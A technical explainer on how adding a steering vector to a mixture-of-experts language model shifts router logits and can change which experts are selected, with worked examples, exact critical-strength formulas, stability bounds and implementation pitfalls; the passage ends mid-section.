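# Router logit margins and when adding a steering vector changes which experts a mixture-of-experts model selects

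## How a mixture-of-experts layer selects experts, and what a steering vector does to it

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on any given input. In a language model, each MoE layer selects experts separately for every token (a word or a piece of one). A small component called the router scores all the experts, and the layer runs the k experts with the highest scores. Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it, by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it runs. The router computes its scores from that internal state, so the added vector changes the scores too. The difference between the kth and (k+1)th highest scores is called the boundary gap, or routing margin. If this gap is small, the added vector can reverse the order of those two experts, and the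 layer then runs a different set of experts.

### The residual stream and the feed-forward network

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, represents each token as a vector of a few thousand numbers and sends it through a stack of layers. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model used in much of the research on routing, the residual stream has 2,048 numbers and passes through 48 layers.

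Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Both take a normalised copy of the residual stream, compute something from it, and add the result back. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models that work this way, with a residual stream 2,880 wide and root mean square normalisation before each attention block and each MoE block. This normalisation divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then usually multiplies each entry by a learned weight.

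In a dense model (one without experts) the feed-forward network runs in full on every token. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the textbook form:

FFN(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x)

Here W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. An MoE layer replaces this one network with n similar networks, each with its own weights, and puts a router in front of them. The aim is to reduce the computation needed for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open MoE model, has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for a given token. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion and uses 5.1 billion. About 98% of its parameters are in the feed-forward part, which the router switches on and off.

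Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, describe the residual stream as both state and instruction, because it encodes the context so far and determines which computation comes next. These roles are hard to separate in a dense model, but an MoE model exposes part of the instruction as a list of expert numbers for each token and layer. The paper plots 500 occurrences of the colon through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, following the top-scoring expert at each layer, and shows visibly different routes for colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce a list and colons in clock times. The colons differed only in the context that earlier layers had written into the residual stream.

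### One token's path through the layer

An MoE layer first normalises a token's residual-stream vector h, which gives the router input x = Norm(h).

The router is a single matrix W with one row w_i for each expert. Multiplying W by x produces one raw score per expert, the router logit:

z_i = w_i · x

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router consists only of a matrix with 128 rows of 2,048 numbers each. It has no hidden layer or nonlinearity between its input and the logits, so simple algebra can predict much about them.

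Next comes top-k selection. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest logits, the selected set S, and skips the rest entirely. It then turns the logits of the selected experts into gate weights with a softmax, a function that makes every weight positive and the sum equal to one:

g_i = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all j in S)

Finally each selected expert E_i processes x, and the layer adds the weighted sum of their outputs to the residual stream:

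y = sum of g_i · E_i(x) over all i in S

The gpt-oss models follow this order. *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) describes the same layer in a different order, with a softmax over all n experts first, then selection of the k largest probabilities, then division by their sum. Both versions select the same experts and give them the same weights, because the exponential function preserves order and the denominator of the first softmax cancels in the division. Not every model rescales the weights in this way, and some recent routers rank experts by a score other than the raw logit, which complicates the algebra but doesn't change the basic mechanism.

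Gate weights can be quite uneven. With eight selected experts, an equal share would be 0.125, but Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, put the weight of a naturally top-ranked expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B at about 0.42. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) averaged the weights by rank at three layers of the same model and reports a gentle decline below the top. It also measured how much each selected expert contributed to individual features, isolated by a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits a model's activations into more interpretable parts). A small number of experts supplied most of the contribution, so a gate weight is a poor guide to how much an expert matters for any one feature.

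Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token and add their output to y whatever the router's scores. Developers disagree about whether shared experts are worth having. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) says that models without one tended to do worse than models with at least one, and that adding more brought little further benefit. For the Qwen3 family, Qwen (2025) dropped the shared experts used in the previous generation. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on post-training, Qwen3.5 has one again. Steering changes a shared expert's input as it does any other expert's, but it cannot cause another expert to replace the shared one.

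The router in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) selects two of eight experts. Some later models have many more experts. The *GLM-5* (2026) report lists 256, of which the router selects eight, and *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a router in Kimi K3 that scores 896.

| Model | Routed experts (n) | Selected (k) | Shared experts | Selected–unselected pairs, k(n − k) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
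| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | none | 12 | *Mixtral of Experts* |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | none | 960 | Qwen |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 128 | 4 | none | 496 | OpenAI |
| GLM-5 | 256 | 8 | 1 | 1,984 | *GLM-5* |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 2 | 14,080 | Li and colleagues |

The fifth column counts the pairs of one selected and one unselected expert that could swap, for one token in one layer. Most of these pairs have scores too far apart for a modest steering vector to swap them, but newer models have many more pairs than Mixtral.

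### Adding a steering vector

Additive steering changes the residual stream at a chosen layer, for some or all tokens, by

h → h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α its strength. The weights of the model stay as they were. Athmaram and colleagues, citing earlier tests on steering vectors, note that the method often works for some behaviours and inputs but not for others.

A common way to obtain v is a difference of means. One collects two sets of text that contrast in the property of interest, for example requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers. One runs the unmodified model on both sets and records the residual-stream vector at the chosen layer, often at the last token of each text. The steering vector is the average over the first set minus the average over the second:

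v = mean(h over set A) − mean(h over set B)

Whatever the two sets have in common tends to cancel, leaving a vector that points from B towards A. Adding a positive multiple of v moves a new token's state towards A, and adding a negative multiple moves it towards B.

This recipe doesn't use the router matrix W. The averages come from runs without steering, and v may well have a component along the rows of W. Adding v changes the differences between the logits unless it shifts every expert's logit by the same amount. *RARE* (2026), which presents a steering method built for MoE models, starts from this problem, arguing that a direction estimated in ordinary runs would disrupt the router logits and redirect tokens to other experts.

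The effect does not stop at the layer where v goes in. The residual stream carries v onward, so every later router receives it too, mixed with whatever changes the intervening attention blocks and experts have made in response. Only the first router sees a shift that one can read directly off W, v and the token's state. (Even there, if v enters before the normalisation step, the normalisation rescales it.)

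"Steering" has a second meaning in the MoE literature. Wang and colleagues, and Athmaram and colleagues, use it to mean editing the router's scores to force particular experts in or out. At the layer where it acts, such an edit changes which experts run and how much weight they get, but not the input each expert receives. Adding v to the hidden state changes the experts' input and may also change which experts are selected. When a steered MoE model behaves differently, either change could be the cause, and the output alone is not enough to tell which.

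### Why a small vector can have an abrupt effect

In a dense model, the feed-forward network is a continuous function of its input, so the change in the layer's output shrinks to zero as the steering vector does. When the vector is small enough, halving it roughly halves the change.

An MoE layer behaves like this only while the selected set of experts stays the same. The experts are continuous and the gate weights vary smoothly with the logits, but top-k selection is discontinuous. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026), a theoretical treatment of MoE learning, points out that near a tie, two routers with almost identical parameters can activate different experts, which does not happen in dense mixtures. A small change in the input can have the same effect, because W and x affect the selection only through their product.

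For example, suppose a layer has four experts, A, B, C and D, and selects two for each token. For one token, the router scores A highest, then B, with C slightly below B and D far below, so the layer selects A and B. We then add a steering vector and gradually increase its strength.

If the vector raises all four logits by the same amount, neither their order nor the gate weights change, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. If it lifts B above A, the gate weights change but the same two experts still run, so this does not count as a selection flip. If it raises C's logit relative to B's, the gap between them shrinks as the steering strength increases, and once C passes B, C runs instead of B. This happens whether C rose while B stayed the same, B fell, or both rose but C rose faster.

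The size of the jump at that moment follows from the formulas above. When B and C are level they have the same logit, so swapping one for the other leaves the softmax denominator unchanged, and A's gate weight with it. C simply takes over B's weight g, and the layer's output jumps by

g · (E_C(x′) − E_B(x′))

where x′ is the steered router input. Since g is the smallest of k weights that sum to one, it can be at most 1/k. That is a half in Mixtral, a quarter in GPT-OSS-120B and an eighth in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Selecting more experts therefore caps the weight that changes hands at a lower level, though two experts with very different outputs can still produce a large jump. The argument needs the ranking and the gate weights to come from the same score. Kimi K3 adds a correction to each expert's score for ranking and leaves it out for weighting, so there the incoming expert can arrive with a different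 weight from the one that its predecessor had.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether such a jump affects what the model writes. Athmaram and colleagues rerouted a colon in a Python type annotation to experts that usually process colons in clock times, by adding a constant to one expert's logit in each of 32 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The share of digits in the text that followed rose from 0.087 to 0.792, compared with 0.018 when they promoted randomly chosen experts. So the choice of experts can change the output drastically. But their intervention gave the promoted expert a gate weight of about 0.96, while an expert that only just enters the selected set gets at most 0.125. When they forced an expert associated with religion into the set at a nominal weight of 0.125, the probability of religious words barely changed (0.95 times the unmodified level, with a wide interval of 0.49 to 1.81).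 Removing one naturally selected expert at one layer also produced no reliable selective drop in the concepts they tested.

This suggests that swapping one expert at the selection boundary will usually have a minor effect, at least in a model that selects eight experts. Many swaps at once may have a larger effect. As a control for their targeted edits, Wang and colleagues suppressed randomly chosen experts across the layers of four models. In 14 of 16 settings, the models generated more tokens than before, often with lower accuracy. This edit is harsher than what a steering vector does near a tie, because it can remove top-ranked experts as well as marginal ones, but it shows that untargeted changes to routing can be harmful.

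## Computing how far the added vector shifts each router logit

The router is a matrix multiplication, so if a vector is added directly to the router input, one can compute the exact change in every logit without running the model. Most steering vectors are added to the residual stream, so they pass through normalisation, and often an attention block, before reaching the router. The calculation needs one extra factor to stay exact through normalisation, and it no longer holds if the vector also passes through attention.

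### A vector added directly to the router input

When αv is added to the router input x, the logit of expert i becomes

z_i′ = w_i · (x + αv) = z_i + α(w_i · v)

The logit shift d_i = w_i · v is the change in expert i's logit per unit of strength. It depends on the layer and the vector but not on the token, so a single product Wv gives every expert's shift for all tokens and strengths.

A small example will serve for the rest of the calculations. Take the four experts A, B, C and D again, with two selected for each token, and let the router input have only three entries. The rows of W are

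w_A = (2.0, −0.5, 0)
w_B = (1.5, 0.2, 0)
w_C = (1.4, 0.1, 0)
w_D = (0.3, 0.4, 0)

For the router input x = (1, 0, 0), the logits are the first column of W: 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.3. The layer selects A and B, and the boundary gap between B and C is 0.1. Adding the steering vector v = (0, 1, 1) shifts the logits by −0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The third entry of v has no effect because the third column of W is zero, so (0, 0, 1) is a router-invisible direction.

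At strength 0.5 the logits are 1.75, 1.6, 1.45 and 0.5. The layer still selects A and B, but A's lead over B has fallen from 0.5 to 0.15, and A's gate weight has fallen from 0.62 to 0.54.

In a real model, the size of the shifts depends on which entries of v are large. Across six MoE models, Ye and colleagues found that router weights concentrate on the dimensions where the hidden state is largest, with a correlation of about 0.6. Probes (simple classifiers) that used only the top 2% of dimensions by activation size predicted the top-ranked expert with 38–78% accuracy, compared with 1–4% for random dimensions. A steering vector with large entries in those few dimensions could therefore shift the logits more than its length suggests. A difference of means may well have such entries, since dimensions with large values can differ more between the two sets of activations, but this is a conjecture.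 The experiments used unsteered activations, so they did not measure the effect of steering.

### Why only differences between shifts matter

A shift c common to all experts changes neither the ranking nor the gate weights, since the factor exp(c) cancels in the softmax. What matters for a selected expert i and an unselected expert j is the difference between their logits:

z_j′ − z_i′ = (z_j − z_i) + α(w_j − w_i) · v

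The product (w_j − w_i) · v is the differential shift. In the example, C's logit rises by 0.1 per unit of strength and B's rises by 0.2, so C falls further behind B. A's logit falls by 0.5, so C gains 0.6 per unit on A. The expert just below the boundary can therefore replace a selected expert other than the one just above it, so a test for selection flips has to compare every selected expert with every unselected one.

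Raw shifts can mislead when the rows of W have a large component in common, since every d_i may then be large while the differences are tiny. The remedy is to subtract the average row w̄ from each row, which gives the centred router:

w̃_i = w_i − w̄

In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) use this matrix to isolate the directions that can change the relative logits. In the example, w̄ is (1.3, 0.05, 0) and the centred shifts are −0.55, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.35. They sum to zero, and the difference between any two of them is the same as before centring. Wang and colleagues subtracted the mean logit from each token's logits, which has the same effect, before training probes on router logits.

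Centring removes one degree of freedom, so a centred router with n experts can respond to at most n − 1 independent directions. Labzin and colleagues found that number in all four models they examined: 15 for 16 experts, 31 for 32, 61 for 62 and 63 for 64. When they kept only those directions of the router's input, every token was still routed to the same experts and the language-modelling loss did not change. For Qwen3-30B-A3B the limit is 127 directions out of 2,048. A steering vector in a random direction would have about 6% of its squared length in the space they span.

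Ye and colleagues split the hidden state in a similar way but without centring, so their "router-visible" part can include a direction that shifts all the logits by the same amount. Such a shift cannot change which experts a router selects if it ranks them by raw logits. The two splits differ by at most one dimension per layer, which matters mainly for removing the part of v that affects routing while keeping as much of the rest as possible.

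### When the vector passes through the normalisation first

Most of these models use root mean square normalisation, or RMSNorm. With h for the residual stream, s for the learned weights (the gain) and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the formula in *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) is

x = s ⊙ h / rms(h)

Implementations also add a tiny constant inside the square root to prevent division by zero. This constant is 10⁻⁶ in the Qwen3-style models in *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), and we can ignore it here.

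The gain can move into the router weights. If a_i = w_i ⊙ s, then the logit before steering is a_i · h / rms(h), and after steering it is

z_i′ = a_i · (h + αv) / rms(h + αv)

The same expression, rearranged to bring out the original logit, is

z_i′ = [rms(h) / rms(h + αv)] · [z_i + (α / rms(h)) · (a_i · v)]

The second bracket is the earlier formula with a_i · v in place of w_i · v and α / rms(h) in place of α. The first bracket is a positive number that is the same for every expert, so it cannot change their order and can be left out when finding which experts a bias-free router will select.

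The effective strength is therefore α / rms(h). If two tokens have the same gaps between their router logits but one has four times the rms(h), that token needs four times the α for the same change in ranking. A fixed α, the usual choice, shifts the logits more for tokens with a small rms(h).

To see the size of this effect in the running example, let all three gains be 1/√3 (about 0.577). The residual streams (1, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0) then both normalise to the router input (1, 0, 0), so the two tokens have identical logits before steering. The last three columns give the logits after adding v at strength 0.5 in three places.

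| Expert | Logit before steering | Shift w_i · v | Centred shift | v added to x | v added to h = (1, 0, 0) | v added to h = (4, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −0.5 | −0.55 | 1.75 | 1.43 | 1.91 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1.60 | 1.31 | 1.50 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.18 | 1.39 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

At strength 2, the larger residual stream would give exactly the figures in the sixth column. The logits for B and C are lower in that column than at the start, even though their shifts are positive, because adding v lengthens the residual stream and the common factor (0.82 here) shrinks every logit.

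This shrinkage brings the logits closer together, which makes the gate weights more equal. The third entry of v contributes to the shrinkage even though it is router-invisible, and without it the common factor would be 0.89. So adding a router-invisible direction before the normalisation doesn't change the ranking, but it can still change the gate weights.

*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Chen and Yao, 2026) reports an ablation in which the router of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chose its usual eight experts but weighted them equally. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 49.7% on WikiText and 20.3% on Python code. The weights become fully equal only in the limit where the common factor shrinks to zero, so a steering vector that lengthens the residual stream by a few per cent should raise perplexity much less through its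 effect on the weights. Drawing the experts at random according to the router's probabilities, instead of taking the top eight, raised perplexity on WikiText by 310%, so in this model, at least, the choice of experts matters more than their weights.

Two properties of the formula are useful for checking code. As α grows, the logits approach a_i · v / rms(v), the scores the router would give to v alone. In the example, these are −0.35, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.28. Adding a positive multiple of h to h leaves the logits unchanged, because the normalisation divides out the change in scale. Code that leaves out the common factor will report a change in this second case for every expert with a nonzero logit.

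### When the vector enters before attention

A vector added at the output of the previous layer, a common place for steering, passes through attention before it reaches the router. It stays in the residual stream, but the attention block also receives it and produces a different output. If Δ is the change in the attention output, the router's normalisation receives

h + αv + Δ

where h is now the unsteered residual stream after attention. Δ is generally not proportional to v, and doubling α need not double it. It can also depend on other tokens. If they carry the steering vector too, attention brings in information from their altered states as well as from the token's own.

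The formula still holds with αv + Δ in place of αv, but the router weights are no longer enough to compute it. Measuring αv + Δ requires running the model with and without steering, recording the residual stream just before the MoE block's normalisation in each run, and taking the difference. Using αv alone gives only a first guess, unless v is added between the attention block and the MoE block, which keeps the prediction exact.

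Later layers need their own calculation even if attention and the experts leave v unchanged, because each router has its own weights and each normalisation its own gain. A vector that contributes nothing to one router's logits can shift the next router's logits considerably. Ye and colleagues found that the part of the hidden state that contributes nothing to a layer's router logits predicted the next layer's top-ranked expert with roughly 65–75% accuracy, compared with about 35% for the part that does contribute.

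Labzin and colleagues looked for a pattern in how the visible part changes with depth. They rotated each layer's router-relevant coordinates into a common frame and fitted one linear map from each layer to the next. The map explained between 39% and 71% of the variance, depending on the model. That is a lot for a single map, but it leaves too much unexplained to predict a boundary gap of a few hundredths. They also fitted the map only to ordinary text without steering.

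### Routers with a bias

Some routers add a learned constant b_i to each logit. OpenAI describes the gpt-oss router only as a standard linear projection, but *gptoss run*, third-party code on Hugging Face, adds a bias to the logits before top-k selection. In that code, the bias affects both the ranking of experts and their gate weights.

For a vector added directly to the router input, the bias changes the starting logits but not the shifts. When the vector passes through RMSNorm first, the logit becomes

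z_i′ = a_i · (h + αv) / rms(h + αv) + b_i

The denominator now divides only the first term. If steering increases the norm of the residual stream, the part of each logit that depends on the token shrinks while the bias stays the same, so the ranking moves towards the order of the biases. The common factor alone can then change which experts are selected.

Suppose expert C in the running example has a bias of 0.05 and the others have none. With h = (1, 0, 0), B starts at 1.5 and C at 1.45. Now add (0, 0, 1), the router-invisible direction, at strength 2. The common factor is 1/√5, or 0.447, which lowers B to 0.671 and C to 0.626 + 0.05 = 0.676. C replaces B, although no expert has any weight on the added direction. The added vector is twice as long as the residual stream, which is far longer than normal, but a smaller vector could cause the same change if the gap between B and C were smaller.

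### Routers with sigmoid scores

Kimi K3 adds a correction to each expert's sigmoid score when ranking experts, but not when weighting them. According to Li and colleagues, the router passes each logit through a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), to get a score between zero and one, and then adds the correction c_i for that expert. DeepSeek-V3 is the model most often associated with this kind of router. Implementations differ in details such as scaling and grouping, so the exact order of operations should come from the model's released code.

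The selection score is σ(z_i) + c_i. For a small logit shift αd_i it changes by approximately

α · σ′(z_i) · d_i, where σ′(z_i) = σ(z_i)(1 − σ(z_i))

The correction drops out because steering doesn't change it. The slope σ′ peaks at 0.25 when the logit is zero and falls towards zero for large positive or negative logits. In the running example, the slopes are 0.105, 0.149, 0.159 and 0.244, so the score shifts per unit of strength are −0.052, 0.030, 0.016 and 0.098. D now has by far the largest shift, partly because its logit is close to zero, where the slope is steepest.

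This approximation has an error of up to about 0.048 times the square of the logit shift. For a logit shift of 0.5, the error can reach 0.012, which is enough to change the predicted ranking of two experts with nearly equal scores. Since the exact value σ(z_i + αd_i) + c_i takes very little compute, the approximation is mainly useful for quickly comparing many vectors.

Without corrections, the sigmoid would preserve the order of the logits, and the selection would follow the same rules as before. With them, a shift common to all experts can change the selection. Suppose C has a correction of 0.01 and the others have none. B then scores 0.818 and C scores 0.812. If every logit rises by one, B scores 0.924 and C scores 0.927. C overtakes B because the sigmoid compresses the difference between them while the correction stays the same size. The centred router therefore loses information that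 matters for such a model, so one should compute the shifts from the original W.

In Kimi K3, the router receives the full normalised vector of 7,168 numbers, but the routed experts receive a projection of that vector to 3,584 numbers. This projection removes at least half of the directions in the router input. A steering vector along one of the removed directions can change which routed experts run without changing the input they receive. The two shared experts still receive the full vector.

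Some routers also divide the experts into groups and select experts only from the best groups. NVIDIA's *core.transformer.moe.router*, the documentation of a widely used training library, lists settings for the number of groups and the number to keep. With groups, an expert can score highly and still not run. Suppose the router in the running example divided its experts into the groups {A, D} and {B, C}, scored each group by the sum of its logits, and kept one. The sums would be 2.3 and 2.9, so the router would select B and C and leave out A, the highest-scoring expert. A steering vector that changes which group is selected can replace several experts at once, so one has to compute its effect on the group scores first.

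### A separate normalisation for the router

In most MoE models, the router and the experts receive the same normalised vector. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the only MoE model in the family that Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes, is an exception. In Google's *Source code for maxtext.models.gemma4*, the router applies an RMSNorm without a gain to the residual stream after attention. It then multiplies the result by 1/√m, where m is the width of the residual stream, and by a learned scale vector. The routed experts receive the same residual stream through a separate RMSNorm with its own gain.

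The earlier formula still works if a_i uses the router's own scale:

a_i = w_i ⊙ (router scale) / √m

Using the gain from the experts' normalisation would give the wrong shifts. Because the router and the experts have separate inputs, adding a vector to the router's normalised input can change which experts are selected without changing what any expert receives, which is impossible when they share one input.

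Two other features of Gemma 4 affect the calculation. The model multiplies the entire output of each layer by a learned scalar, which according to Google DeepMind keeps the activations within the range of 16-bit arithmetic. This scales a steering vector added just before the multiplication, but not one added just after. Gemma 4 also normalises the combined output of its routed experts, as the equations in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) show. The output is therefore not a plain weighted sum, and the size of its jump when the selected experts change depends on the normalisation as well as the gate weight.

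*Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* proposes an experimental architecture, BRAID, whose early router, like Gemma's router, has an RMSNorm separate from the one for the experts. The choice of gain therefore needs checking for each model.

### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to add or record a vector on the wrong side of the normalisation. Researchers usually do both with a hook, a function attached to one module of the model that can read or change that module's input. In many implementations the router module receives the normalised vector, so a hook on its input gives x. In Gemma 4 the normalisation is part of the router, so the same hook gives h. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.gemma4_moe.model* notes that the router receives the unnormalised residual stream while the experts receive a normalised input. For the larger residual stream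 in the table, treating a vector added to h as if it were added to x would predict that A's logit falls by 0.25, when it actually falls by 0.09.

Leaving out the gain is harder to notice, because the result often looks plausible. If all gains were equal, the omission would only rescale the shifts. Trained gains usually differ between dimensions, so a differential shift can even have the wrong sign. With the steering vector (1, 1, 0) and the router weights of the running example, the shifts of A and B without gains are 1.5 and 1.7, so B appears to catch up with A. With gains of 1, 0.2 and 1, the shifts are 1.9 and 1.54, and A pulls further ahead. Some tools fold the gain into W when they load a model, and applying it again would count it twice.

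A test on a few tokens catches both errors before any steering. The value of a_i · h / rms(h) plus any bias, computed from each token's recorded h, should match the router logit that the model produces, up to rounding.

The third mistake is to read probabilities as logits. Software uses these names inconsistently. NVIDIA uses "logits" for the router's raw output, "scores" for the values the router uses to select experts, and "probs" for the weights that combine the experts' outputs. In *gptoss run*, the router module returns gate weights with zeros for all unselected experts, so its output is not enough to recover the boundary gap.

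Gaps between experts also look much smaller in probabilities than in logits. In the running example, B and C have softmax probabilities of 0.259 and 0.235, a difference of 0.025, while their logits differ by 0.1. The distortion grows with the number of experts. According to Chen and Yao, the top 8 of 256 experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have an average total probability of 0.182 on WikiText, and the top 16 have 0.262, so the experts ranked 9th to 16th average about 0.01 each. For two experts at that level, a logit gap of 0.1 is a probability gap of 0.001. Comparing that probability gap with a logit shift would make almost any steering vector seem able to change the selection.

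If a model returns softmax probabilities for all experts, the difference between two experts' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. If it returns sigmoid scores, each expert's logit is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the expert's score before the per-expert correction.

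## Testing whether the shift changes the selected set

A steering vector changes the selection when the logit of an unselected expert passes that of a selected one. If the router ranks experts by their logits, the exact strength at which this happens can be computed from the original logits and the logit shifts d_i = w_i · v. Several papers give simpler conditions that guarantee an unchanged selection, but these can be far stricter than necessary.

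### The exact condition

Let S be the set of experts that the layer selects without steering. The selection stays the same as long as every expert in S has a higher logit than every expert outside it. At strength α, expert i in S leads expert j outside S by

(z_i − z_j) − α(d_j − d_i)

The first term is the original lead, and the second is the amount by which steering reduces it. The selected set therefore changes if and only if at least one such pair satisfies

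α(d_j − d_i) > z_i − z_j

If d_j − d_i is zero or negative, j never catches up with i at any positive strength. In every other pair the two logits meet at (z_i − z_j) / (d_j − d_i), and the critical strength is the smallest of these values:

α* = min of (z_i − z_j) / (d_j − d_i), over all i in S and j outside S with d_j > d_i

At exactly α* the two logits are equal, and the selection depends on how the software breaks ties. Just above α*, j replaces i. If no pair has a positive differential shift, no positive steering strength changes the selection.

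In the running example, the layer selects A and B, so there are four pairs to check.

| Selected | Unselected | Original lead | Differential shift | Strength at which they meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| A | D | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.89 |
| B | C | 0.1 | −0.1 | never |
| B | D | 1.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 |

The critical strength is 1.0, where A and C both have a logit of 1.5 and B has 1.7. At a slightly higher strength, the layer selects B and C and drops A, which had the highest logit before steering.

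Only the smallest value in the last column is guaranteed to be a selection flip. D passes A at 1.89, but A has already left the set by then. The next flip comes at 3.67, when D passes C. The table omits this pair because neither expert was in the original set. Following the selection beyond α* requires listing the pairs again for the new set.

At negative strengths, which steer away from a property, only pairs with a negative differential shift can change the selection. Here the only such pair is B and C, whose logits both equal 1.3 at a strength of −1.0. The layer therefore selects A and B at every strength between −1.0 and 1.0. It drops B below that range and A above it.

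The calculation takes three steps:

1. Multiply W by v once for the layer, which gives all the shifts.
2. For each token, take the unsteered logits and divide the experts into selected and unselected.
3. Compute the lead and the differential shift for every pair, discard the pairs whose differential shift is not positive, and keep the smallest ratio.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test takes at most 960 divisions per token and layer. Computing the logits takes 128 × 2,048, or about 262,000, multiplications, so the test adds little computation.

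If the strength α is already fixed, we can add αd_i to each logit and compare the lowest result inside the original set S with the highest outside it, without going through the pairs. The selection has changed if the lowest minus the highest is negative. Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026) define the margin of a selection in the same way in *MoRE*, a router design for layers with very many experts, as the lowest selected score minus the highest unselected one. The critical strength also shows how much further α can increase before the selection changes.

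For a vector that passes through a bias-free RMSNorm before it reaches the router, the effective strength is α / rms(h), so

α* = rms(h) · min of (z_i − z_j) / ((a_j − a_i) · v)

with the minimum again over pairs whose denominator is positive. The two residual streams (1, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0), which produce identical logits before steering, have critical strengths of 1.0 and 4.0.

### Why comparing the shift with the gap is not enough

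Whether a logit's shift exceeds the gap does not determine whether the selection flips, despite the common shorthand that it does. In the running example at strength 0.5, A's logit has moved by 0.25 and D's by 0.2, both at least twice the boundary gap of 0.1, but the layer still selects A and B. Smaller shifts can also change the selection. If a selected expert leads its rival by 0.1, then falls by 0.06 while the rival rises by 0.06, the two swap places although neither logit has moved by as much as the gap.

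The differential shift corrects this mistake only when applied to every pair. C replaces A even though C starts six times closer to B than to A. The first pair to swap is the one with the smallest ratio of lead to differential shift, which may not be the pair ranked k and k + 1.

A small boundary gap therefore means that some small change in the logits would flip the selection, but a given steering vector may not flip it. A large gap is more informative because the experts ranked k and k + 1 are the closest selected–unselected pair, so every other such pair is at least γ apart.

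### Bounds that guarantee an unchanged selection

Since every selected expert leads every unselected one by at least γ, the selection is safe if no lead can shrink by that much. The fastest that any lead could shrink, per unit of strength, is

M = (largest d_j outside S) − (smallest d_i in S)

The selection cannot change while αM < γ. In the example, M is 0.4 − (−0.5) = 0.9, so the selection cannot change at any strength α below 0.111.

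A cruder version uses only the largest absolute shift. If every logit changes by less than γ/2, a selected expert falls by less than half the gap and an unselected one rises by less than half, so they cannot meet. The guarantee is then

α < γ / (2 · max |d_i|)

which gives 0.1 in the example. M is never more than twice the largest absolute shift, so this half-gap rule is never better than the bound based on M.

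The half-gap rule appears in several papers that aren't about steering. Labzin and colleagues prove it for the case where a predicted input replaces the router's actual input, with the logit error in place of αd_i. *Modeling Expert Interactions in Sparse Mixture of Experts via Graph Structures* (2025) uses the same argument to prove a stability result for a router that mixes its scores through a matrix before ranking them. If that matrix multiplies differences between score vectors by at most ρ < 1, the allowed change in the input scores rises from γ/2 to γ/(2ρ).

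*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) extends the rule to a sequence of routing decisions. The selected sets stay the same if the accumulated deviation remains within the margin at every step. The same reasoning applies to a steered transformer, where a vector that doesn't change the selection at one layer can still change it at the next, because the next layer has its own margin and receives the accumulated deviation. The paper also notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the selection may stay the same even when the condition fails.

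The guarantee covers the router's choice, but some systems also limit how many tokens an expert may process at once, so *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (Yu, Wang and Chen, 2026) states the rule as holding before capacity limits apply. Under such a limit, changing the experts selected for one token could fill up an expert that the router also selected for another token, even if steering leaves the second token's ranking unchanged.

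Adding the same constant to all the shifts cannot change the selection, but it does change the largest absolute shift and so the half-gap bound. With the centred shifts, which correspond to the centred logits in Labzin and colleagues' proposition, the largest absolute shift in the example is 0.55 and the guarantee falls slightly, to 0.091. The best constant puts the highest and lowest shifts at equal distances from zero. The bound then becomes

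α < γ / (max d_i − min d_i)

or 0.111 in the example. It needs only the token's boundary gap and the range of the shifts, so it still works when someone has stored the gaps but not the individual logits.

*ReMoE* (2026), which describes a method for making a model reuse experts already in memory, states the half-gap rule for routing probabilities instead of logits. This version is also valid, but in the example it guarantees an unchanged selection only up to a strength of about 0.074. At that strength, A's probability, the largest of the four, has fallen by half the 0.025 gap between the probabilities of B and C.

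All these guarantees stop at or below about a tenth of the true critical strength because they allow for the worst case, in which the fastest-rising expert is just below the boundary and the fastest-falling one is just above it. In the example, D rises fastest but has the lowest logit, and A falls fastest but has the highest. The worst case should also be unlikely in a larger layer. If the shifts of 128 experts were independent draws from a normal distribution, their range would average about 5.2 standard deviations, whereas the differential shift between two particular experts would have a standard deviation only about 1.4 times that of a single expert's shift.

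### Distance to the nearest boundary

Sometimes one knows roughly how long the added vector is but not its direction, for example when an attention block has altered it. Since |w_i · v| is at most ‖w_i‖ · ‖v‖, the half-gap rule gives a bound that depends only on length:

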